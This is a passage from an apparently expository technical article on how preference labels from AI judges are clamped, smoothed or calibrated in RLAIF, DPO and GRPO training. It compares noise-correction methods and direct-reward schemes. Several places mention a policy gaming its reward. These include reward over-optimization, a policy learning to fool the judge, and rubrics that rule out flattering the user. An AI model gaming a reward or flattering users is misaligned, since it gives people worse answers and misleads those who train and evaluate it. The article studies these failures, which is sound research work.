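| 1 | none (unlimited) | 0.60 | 0.41 |

The last column is almost exactly $0.4\,(2p-1)$, which is linear in $p$. Without clamping, increasing $p$ from 0.95 to 1 raises the margin from 2.94 to infinity, while increasing it from 0.50 to 0.55 adds only 0.20. With clamping, both steps add about 0.04, so training puts little pressure on the policy to gain the last few percent of agreement.

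Other researchers have built such a straight line into the training loss. *Identity preference optimization* (IPO), a variant of direct preference optimization (DPO), aims to increase the probability that a response wins, rather than its Bradley-Terry score. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* gives a soft-label version of IPO whose target margin is proportional to $2p-1$. The paper describes IPO as a remedy for the over-optimization that the Bradley-Terry assumption causes in DPO. Clamping labels that are nearly hard produces a similar target without changing the loss.

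With greedy decoding, the graded information survives only to the extent that similar pairs get different verdicts.

### Three responses that don't fit one scale

Clamping can also make labels inconsistent with each other. Suppose the unclamped labels are 0.80 for A over B, 0.80 for B over C, and 0.94 for A over C. Scores spaced 1.39 apart fit all three labels. Clamping turns every label into 0.6. The first two labels then put A 0.41 above B and B 0.41 above C. That puts A 0.81 above C, which implies a probability of 0.69 for that pair, but its clamped label is 0.6.

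The preference model has to compromise. By symmetry, the best scores are $d$, 0 and $-d$. The two neighbouring pairs then have a margin of $d$ and the outer pair has a margin of $2d$. Setting the slope of the total loss to zero gives

$$2\bigl(\sigma(d) - 0.6\bigr) + 2\bigl(\sigma(2d) - 0.6\bigr) = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \sigma(d) + \sigma(2d) = 1.2$$

The solution is $d \approx 0.27$. The model gives the neighbouring pairs a probability of 0.57 and the outer pair 0.63, so it matches none of its labels. The order is still right, but the gap between A and C has shrunk from 2.77 to 0.54.

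Smoothing has the same problem to a lesser degree. Temperature scaling avoids it because dividing all the margins by the same number keeps them consistent.

With more responses, the compromise caps the reward gap. If $n$ responses have a clear ranking and every pair is labelled 0.6, the gap between the best and the worst is roughly $0.8\,(n-1)/n$, which levels off near 0.8 as $n$ grows. This would limit how much a policy could gain from extreme responses.

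The ceiling exists only if the training data include comparisons between very good and very bad responses. If the data compare only responses close in quality, the 0.41 steps add up and no label limits their total. Constitutional AI used one pair per prompt, so the preference model had to combine what it learned from different prompts. If it learned to add 0.41 each for condemning a hostile question, reassuring the user and offering to listen, a response that did all three would score 1.22 higher than one that did none. Clamping makes each step smaller but doesn't stop a policy from accumulating many of them.

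### Training on labels that may be wrong

Estimates of label noise test the assumption behind smoothing more directly. *ROPO* (2024) cites studies in which 20 to 40 percent of preference labels, from both human and AI annotators, were noisy. The textbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts most real annotation noise between 5 and 20 percent. The 40 percent noise rate that clamping implies is at the top of the first range and twice the top of the second.

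*Conservative DPO* applies label smoothing to DPO. *Robust DPO*, which *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) introduced, makes the opposite correction. It subtracts the loss for the flipped label and rescales the result:

$$L_{\text{robust}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,L_1(m) - \varepsilon\,L_0(m)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

where $L_1$ is the loss if the label is right and $L_0$ the loss if it is reversed. Its slope is the predicted probability minus $(1-\varepsilon)/(1-2\varepsilon)$, so training proceeds as if the label were greater than 1. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$ this effective label is 1.125, and for $\varepsilon = 0.4$ it is 3.

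Smoothing goes in the wrong direction as a correction for random errors, because random flips already pull the average label towards 0.5. If people prefer A 90 percent of the time and 10 percent of the labels are flipped, the average recorded label is 0.82. Robust DPO restores the average to 0.90, while smoothing lowers it to 0.76, as though the labels had been flipped a second time. The advantage of smoothing is that the margin that best fits a single label is always finite, whereas under robust DPO it is unlimited.

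Two methods correct each pair separately. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) uses the policy's own margin to estimate the probabilities that a label is right, that it is reversed and that the pair is a tie, then weights three losses by those probabilities. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) gives each pair a reliability weight. Training uses the label as given at a weight of 1, ignores the pair at 0.5 and reverses the label at 0. The method lowers the weight only when the policy contradicts the label.

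Luo and colleagues compared these methods on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. They randomly flipped some of the labels in 19,852 pairs and trained on the pairs for two epochs. For conservative and robust DPO, they set the assumed flip rate to the true share of flipped labels. The table shows how often a reward model scored each policy's responses higher than those of a policy trained by ordinary DPO on the unflipped labels.

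| Method | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| Conservative DPO (smoothing) | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% |
| Robust DPO | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| PLC-DPO | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| Reliability weights | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

Smoothing did worse than ordinary DPO, which leaves the wrong labels as they are, and robust DPO did better than both. This ranking matches the size of the margins the three methods train toward. When 30 percent of the labels are flipped, a pair with a certain winner gets an average target of 1 under robust DPO, 0.70 under ordinary DPO and 0.58 under smoothing. Weaker targets seem to have hurt performance in this experiment.

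Smoothing also did poorly on data without added errors. Cho and colleagues tested three models on seven sets of prompts, and conservative DPO did worse than ordinary DPO in 18 of the 21 combinations.

The two newest methods beat ordinary DPO even when no labels are flipped, so their gains can't come only from finding flipped labels. Luo and colleagues found that PLC-DPO's corrections fell on flipped pairs no more often than they would by chance. Reliability weights targeted flipped pairs better, placing 26 to 51 percent of the total correction on them, but the resulting policies were no better.

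Luo and colleagues prove a limit on how well any method can detect flipped labels. When each pair has one label, the true margin $m$ is known, and a label is as likely to be flipped as not, the chance of misjudging whether it is flipped is at least $1/(1+e^{|m|})$. For a pair with a true margin of 1.39, that is 20 percent.

*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* uses a toy problem to show how a target that is too weak can harm training. A policy chooses among 100 actions with steadily changing rewards, and the training data cluster around two of them, one with a low reward. Training on soft targets fitted the preferences accurately but left the policy's most likely action in the low-reward cluster, whereas hard labels moved the policy towards high rewards. Clamped labels could have the same drawback as soft targets if the starting policy strongly favours poor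 responses. Constitutional AI reduces this risk by first fine-tuning the policy on revised, less harmful answers.

Reinforcement learning against a preference model gives a policy many more chances to exploit errors than DPO does. A weaker target can therefore help in constitutional AI even if it hurts in DPO.

An AI judge's errors are often systematic, and smoothing and clamping can't separate systematic errors from real preferences. Afzali, Afsharrad and colleagues (2025), in *One Goal, Many Challenges*, trained Llama-2-7B on data in which 30 or 50 percent of the pairs favoured much longer responses. Smoothing produced shorter answers on average than ordinary DPO (366 against 407 tokens at 30 percent, and 361 against 418 at 50 percent). But GPT-4 preferred the smoothed policy to the starting model in 34 and 29 percent of cases respectively, compared with 36 and 35 percent for ordinary DPO.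 With 150 prompts per test, these differences in win rate could be due to chance. The results are consistent with smoothing having weakened all the effects of training, including the useful ones.

### Limiting over-optimization

The stronger case for moderate labels comes from research on *reward over-optimization*, in which a policy's reward keeps rising while the quality of its responses falls. In *Iterative Data Smoothing*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024) attribute this partly to hard labels on rarely compared responses.

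In the paper's example, option A has a true reward of 1, and options B and C have true rewards of 0. The data contain 1,000 comparisons of A with B, enough to estimate the margin between them well, but only one of A with C. A has a 27 percent chance of losing that single comparison. If it loses, fitting the hard label pushes C's score infinitely far above A's, and the policy learns to choose C.

Clamping these labels to 40–60 percent makes C's false lead over A finite, so a strong enough penalty for drift can restrain it. But clamping doesn't correct the order. If A loses its one comparison with C, the label for A is 0.4, and C still comes out 0.41 ahead. Clamping also shrinks A's real lead over B from 1 to 0.18.

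Zhu and colleagues instead soften each label according to how much evidence supports it. After every round of training, they move each label part of the way towards the preference model's current prediction. The model starts with equal scores, so it predicts 0.5 for every pair. It learns frequent comparisons quickly, before their labels have changed much. For rare comparisons, the labels drift to 0.5 before the model has learned them, so the false lead never develops. The method depends on stopping training in time, because the only stable end point of their equations has every label at 0.5.

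They tested the method on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, with labels generated by a 6-billion-parameter reward model that served as the ground truth. Preference models with 125 million to 3 billion parameters began to overfit hard labels after one or two epochs, while the error of models trained on softened labels kept falling. When they trained a small policy against these models, the true reward eventually declined with hard labels but kept growing with softened ones. Bai and colleagues describe the same pattern for clamping, but they relied on their impression from reading responses rather than a measured true reward.

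Zhu and colleagues attribute the problem to random variation in the labels, and note that bias may contribute too. Constitutional AI had only one label per harmlessness pair, so its preference model probably had few training examples of many kinds of response. Clamping limits the damage from noisy labels on these rare kinds, but it also weakens labels that thousands of similar pairs support.

### Later work on constitutional AI

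Anthropic's follow-up paper, *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, didn't need clamping. It went back to a pretrained feedback model that answers without reasoning and used that model's normalized probabilities as the targets.

Zhang (2025), in *Constitution or Collapse?*, repeated the constitutional AI procedure with Llama 3-8B, using hard labels from GPT-4o and DPO in place of a preference model. Zhang excluded the 3 percent of pairs on which GPT-4o gave no preference. The share of harmful requests that succeeded fell from 71 to 42 percent, but some responses ended in a loop of polite closings such as "Have a great day! :)". Zhang traced the loops to an earlier stage of training. Many of the revised answers used for fine-tuning contained repeated emojis, and the model had learned to repeat itself before it saw any preference label. So although the loops resemble the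 stock reassurance of 2022, stock phrases alone don't show that the labels used to train a policy were too confident.

*Reverse Constitutional AI* (Fang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports the only later test of the 40–60 range. Responses were more coherent and more varied with clamping than without it, but the test clamped the preference model's predicted probability and left the labels hard. Clamping the prediction removes the gradient for a pair once its margin passes 0.41 in either direction, so the model can stop learning from a pair even when it strongly prefers the wrong response. Clamping the label instead keeps the gradient, which pulls any larger margin back towards 0.41.

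## Using the judge's probability directly as the reward

Clamping, smoothing and temperature scaling change a label before a preference model learns from it. A developer can also skip the preference model and have the judge score each response during reinforcement learning, using the rescaled score as the reward.

### Direct RLAIF

Lee and colleagues at Google tried this and called it *direct RLAIF*. They wanted to avoid what they call staleness. A preference model learns from responses that the starting policy wrote, and as training changes the policy, its new responses resemble them less and less. Retraining the preference model on fresh comparisons would help, but it takes time.

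In direct RLAIF, the judge sees one response at a time. For summaries, the prompt asks for a score from 1 (awful) to 10 (perfect), shows the Reddit post and the summary, and ends with "SCORE:". The developer then turns the judge's probabilities into a reward:

1. Read the probability of each score from 1 to 10 and rescale the ten probabilities to sum to one.
2. Average the scores, weighting each by its probability, which gives $s = \sum_{i=1}^{10} i\,P(i)$.
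3. Rescale $s$ to the range from −1 to 1, for example with $r = (s - 5.5)/4.5$.

Some models write 10 as two tokens, 1 and 0. The first token is then the same for a 10 and a 1, so the developer has to read the second token too.

In the earlier example, the judge's average scores are 7.4 for response X and 6.8 for response Y. The rewards are 0.42 and 0.29, a difference of 0.13. The same score distributions gave a preference label of 0.76, which means that X should win 76 percent of the time and corresponds to a margin of 1.15. A developer can compensate for the smaller difference by lowering $\beta$, the weight of the penalty for drift, but the method still doesn't tie that difference to a win rate. A judge that scores every response between 6 and 8 produces smaller differences in reward than one that uses the whole scale, even if both rank the responses identically.

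The reward gap between two responses can't exceed 2, however confident the judge is, but training can still strongly favor the higher-scoring response. Lee and colleagues maximize $(1-\beta)$ times the reward minus $\beta$ times the divergence from the starting policy. They report using $\beta = 0.05$ for reinforcement learning. At that value, a one-point difference on the ten-point scale makes the optimal policy's odds of producing the higher-scoring response rather than the other about 68 times the starting policy's odds.

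The judge in the direct RLAIF tests was the smallest PaLM 2 model, the same size as the policy. The table shows how often human evaluators preferred the first policy's summaries to the second's.

| First policy | Second policy | Win rate | Corrected for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct RLAIF, small judge | Starting policy | 74% | 65% |
| Preference model, small judge | Starting policy | 68% | 59% |
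| Preference model, largest PaLM 2 as judge | Starting policy | 71% | 59% |
| Direct RLAIF, small judge | Preference model, small judge | 60% | 56% |

In helpful dialogue, direct RLAIF beat the starting policy in 66 percent of comparisons, although the judge and the starting policy were exactly the same model.

Lee and colleagues suggest two reasons for the improvement over the preference model. Asking the judge directly may avoid the loss of accuracy from training another model to copy its preferences, and the reward doesn't go stale. They didn't test these explanations separately, and their figures give little support to the first. The small judge's labels matched human choices on 62.7 percent of pairs, while the preference model trained on those labels matched human choices on 66.4 percent. The two figures come from different sets of pairs, so the comparison is rough.

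The improvement could also come from asking the judge an easier question. The small judge had a strong position bias when it compared two summaries, which weakens labels averaged over both orders. Scoring one summary at a time avoids this bias. One could test this explanation by turning the separate scores into labels, training a preference model on them, and seeing how much of the improvement remains.

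Direct RLAIF avoids labelling pairs and training a preference model, but the judge has to score every response during reinforcement learning. Lee and colleagues chose a small judge to reduce this computation. The policy may also over-optimize, since it now trains directly against the judge.

### A calibrated probability of being correct

A judge's score has a clear meaning if it is the probability of something a developer can check. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) used the probability that an answer to a mathematics problem is correct.

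They built their judge, a typed decision model, by adding a trained read-out to Qwen3.8-27B. The read-out is a component that converts the model's internal state at the end of the prompt into probabilities for the listed options. In the prompt, they ask whether the final answer is correct and list two options, "correct" and "incorrect".

Agnihotri and Kapoor average the probability of "correct" over both orders of the options and then apply Platt scaling. The scaling multiplies the log-odds by 1.036 and subtracts 0.556, so a raw probability of 0.9 becomes 0.85 and a raw 0.5 becomes 0.36. They fitted the multiplier and offset on 1,024 answers written by four other models and kept them fixed during training.

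The policy was Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model. Agnihotri and Kapoor trained it with each of four rewards, keeping every other setting the same, and compared the results with the untrained model. At each of 100 training steps, the policy wrote eight answers to each of 32 problems. The first reward was the judge's probability from its trained read-out. The second used the same underlying Qwen3.8-27B model, prompt, order averaging and correction procedure, but replaced the trained read-out with the ordinary token probabilities of the option letters. The other two were the answer key and a coin flip.

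They also checked every answer against the answer key in every run, even when the result didn't affect the reward. This let them measure calibration on the policy's own answers as the policy changed. The table shows the results, along with accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 test problems.

| Reward | Expected calibration error during training | MATH500 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 72.2% |
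| Coin flip | – | 72.8% |
| Token probabilities | 0.141 | 75.5% |
| Trained read-out | 0.074 | 76.8% |
| Answer key | – | 76.9% |

Both judges improved the policy, and the trained read-out did about as well as the answer key without seeing any reference answers. The read-out's calibration error was about half that of the token probabilities, but the study doesn't establish that it trained a better policy. The 1.3-point difference between the two policies has a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.5 to 3.1. Agnihotri and Kapoor trained only one policy per reward, and evaluating the same policy twice changed its score by about a point.

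The read-out's average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy throughout training. If the policy had learned to fool the judge, the reward would have risen above the accuracy. However, the run lasted only 100 steps, and over-optimization often appears late. Scoring the answers took 146 of the 340 seconds in each training step, even though the judge wrote no text.

### Why ranking can matter more than calibration

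The training algorithm helps explain why halving the calibration error made so little difference. Agnihotri and Kapoor used a form of *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), which compares the answers that the policy writes to the same problem. Each answer gets an *advantage*, its reward minus the group's average:

$$A_i = r_i - \bar{r}$$

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. If a judge gives every answer in a group a reward that is 0.1 too low, the judge is miscalibrated, but the advantages don't change. The rewards from token probabilities averaged 0.09 to 0.13 below the true accuracy. Any part of that error shared by all the answers in a group didn't affect the policy.

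Errors that differ between answers do matter, especially if they change the ranking. The trained read-out also ranked answers slightly better than the token probabilities did. Given a random correct answer and a random wrong one, it scored the correct one higher 95.6 percent of the time, compared with 94.3 percent. When only one of the eight answers to a problem was correct, it ranked that answer first 59.3 percent of the time, compared with 52.3 percent. But in 57 percent of the groups, all eight answers were right or all eight were wrong, so better ranking of correct over wrong answers couldn't help.

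Standard GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Agnihotri and Kapoor left this step out so that the reward would keep its scale. The table shows what the division does to made-up groups of four answers.

| Judge's probabilities | Advantages | Advantages after division |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.70, 0.30, 0.10 | +0.40, +0.20, −0.20, −0.40 | +1.26, +0.63, −0.63, −1.26 |
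| 0.80, 0.60, 0.20, 0.00 | +0.40, +0.20, −0.20, −0.40 | +1.26, +0.63, −0.63, −1.26 |
| 0.54, 0.52, 0.48, 0.46 | +0.04, +0.02, −0.02, −0.04 | +1.26, +0.63, −0.63, −1.26 |
| 0.999, 0.97, 0.03, 0.001 | +0.50, +0.47, −0.47, −0.50 | +1.03, +0.97, −0.97, −1.03 |

The judge barely distinguishes between the answers in the third row, but after division they affect the policy as much as the answers in the first row. This is a particular problem for graded rewards. When all eight answers are correct, an answer key gives them the same reward, so the policy learns nothing from the group. A judge gives them slightly different probabilities, and division turns these differences, which may be pure noise, into full-sized advantages.

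The last row shows how overconfidence affects a direct reward. Raising a label from 0.97 to 0.999 nearly doubles a preference model's target margin, from 3.48 to 6.91, but adds only 0.03 when the probability is the reward. Overconfidence therefore can't produce huge rewards, but it pushes nearly all of them towards 0 or 1, which makes answers at the same end hard to tell apart.

A temperature of 2.5 would change the last row's probabilities to 0.94, 0.80, 0.20 and 0.06. After division, the advantages of the top two answers would be 1.17 and 0.80 instead of 1.03 and 0.97. So a temperature correction can change what the policy learns even though it never changes the ranking. If the developer used the log-odds as the reward, division would cancel the temperature exactly.

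Clamping would be poorly suited to this kind of training. Limiting the probabilities to between 0.4 and 0.6 would give 0.6, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.4 for both the first and the last row. Division would then restore the advantages to +1 and −1, so clamping would not weaken the reward, but it would remove the difference between the top two answers.

### Overconfidence on hard problems

When every answer in a group is wrong, an answer key gives the policy nothing to learn from, but a judge can still reward the better attempts. Agnihotri and Kapoor tested this on 1,758 training problems that the policy initially solved in at most three of eight attempts.

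For this test, they also asked the judge which step of each solution contains the first error. From its answer they computed the solution's *progress* $g$, the expected share of steps before the first error. If $p$ is the probability that the final answer is correct, the reward is

$$r = p + (1-p)\cdot 0.5\,g$$

An answer that is certainly correct gets a reward of 1, and one that is certainly wrong gets at most 0.5, depending on how far it got. After 50 training steps, this reward raised MATH500 accuracy from 72.2 to 74.1 percent, compared with 75.3 percent when the reward came from the answer key. The 1.2-point gap between the two rewards is within the uncertainty of a single run.

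The judge was overconfident on the hard problems. It gave the answers an average probability of 0.28 of being correct, but only 17 percent were. The constant in Platt scaling is a likely cause, since 36 percent of the answers used to fit it were correct. This would also explain why the probabilities were slightly too low in the main experiment, where more than 36 percent of the answers were correct. Agnihotri and Kapoor propose refitting the correction on about a hundred hard answers.

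On average, correct answers earned a reward of 0.73 and wrong answers 0.41, a much smaller gap than the 1 and 0 the answer key would give. Agnihotri and Kapoor attribute the weaker result to overconfidence, but the partial credit also narrows the gap. Failed attempts had an average progress of 0.51, so a typical wrong answer would get about 0.26 even if the judge were certain it was wrong. In another run, correct answers got a reward of 1 from the answer key and wrong answers only the partial credit. This policy reached 75.7 percent, so partial credit alone didn't seem to do harm.

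These results cover only correctness, which can be checked against an answer key; fitting the correction for preference would require human votes. The trained read-out was also less accurate than an ordinary preference model at choosing the better response, scoring 89.1 against 95.1 percent on RM-Bench and 85.2 against 89.4 percent on RewardBench 2. Both researchers work for FuturixAI, the company that built the decision model, and they trained only one small policy, on mathematics.

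### What AI developers disclose

Anthropic's follow-up to constitutional AI still trained a preference model on soft labels. The Chinese developers Moonshot AI and DeepSeek later described judges that apply written rubrics.

*Kimi K2* (Moonshot AI, 2025) describes a method for open-ended tasks, such as creative writing. The policy writes several responses to a prompt, and the same model ranks them by comparing pairs against rubrics. Some rubrics describe general aims, such as clarity, while others rule out ways of gaming the reward, such as opening with praise for the user's question or explaining why the response is good. The developers keep updating the judge during training with results from tasks that have checkable answers.

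The training objective is to minimize the average of

$$\left(r_i - \bar{r} - \tau \ln\frac{\pi(y_i)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i)}\right)^2$$

over the responses $y_i$ in a group, where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that wrote them and $\tau$ controls how far each update can go. The expression in brackets is zero when the log-probability of a response has changed by $(r_i - \bar{r})/\tau$. The odds between responses A and B are then multiplied by $e^{(r_A - r_B)/\tau}$, the same form as the optimal policy under a penalty for drift. The objective subtracts the group's average but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the size of the rewards matters.

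However, the report gives no formula for turning the ranking into rewards and doesn't mention the judge's token probabilities, so readers can't tell whether a clear win gets a higher reward than a narrow one. If the reward depends only on rank, eight nearly identical responses get the same spread of rewards as eight very different ones.

Another concern is that a model used as both judge and policy may favour its own writing. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) lists this self-preference among the known biases of AI feedback. Subtracting the group's average reward would remove the bias if the judge favoured all the policy's responses equally, but not if it favoured the policy's most typical phrasing. In that case, training would make the responses more alike.

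The Kimi K2 team warns that its rubrics may favour responses that sound confident, partly because the rubrics penalize phrases such as "I might be wrong". The team suggests that later versions could handle "calibrated uncertainty" better. Agnihotri and Kapoor cite this warning when they discuss whether judges' scores are calibrated, but it concerns how the policy expresses uncertainty in its answers.

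The available descriptions of two models released in 2026 are second-hand. According to Agnihotri and Kapoor, DeepSeek-V4 replaces separate scoring models with the policy itself, which judges responses by following a rubric and writing out its evaluation. They describe Kimi K3's judge as an agent that writes a rubric and then ranks the responses in a tournament of pairwise comparisons. Tim Rots (2026) also lists an "agentic generative reward model" among the training components in *Kimi K3*, an independent implementation of the published design.

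Each match in such a tournament produces a hard label if it records only a winner. Agnihotri and Kapoor note that neither Moonshot AI nor DeepSeek reports whether its judge's scores are calibrated.
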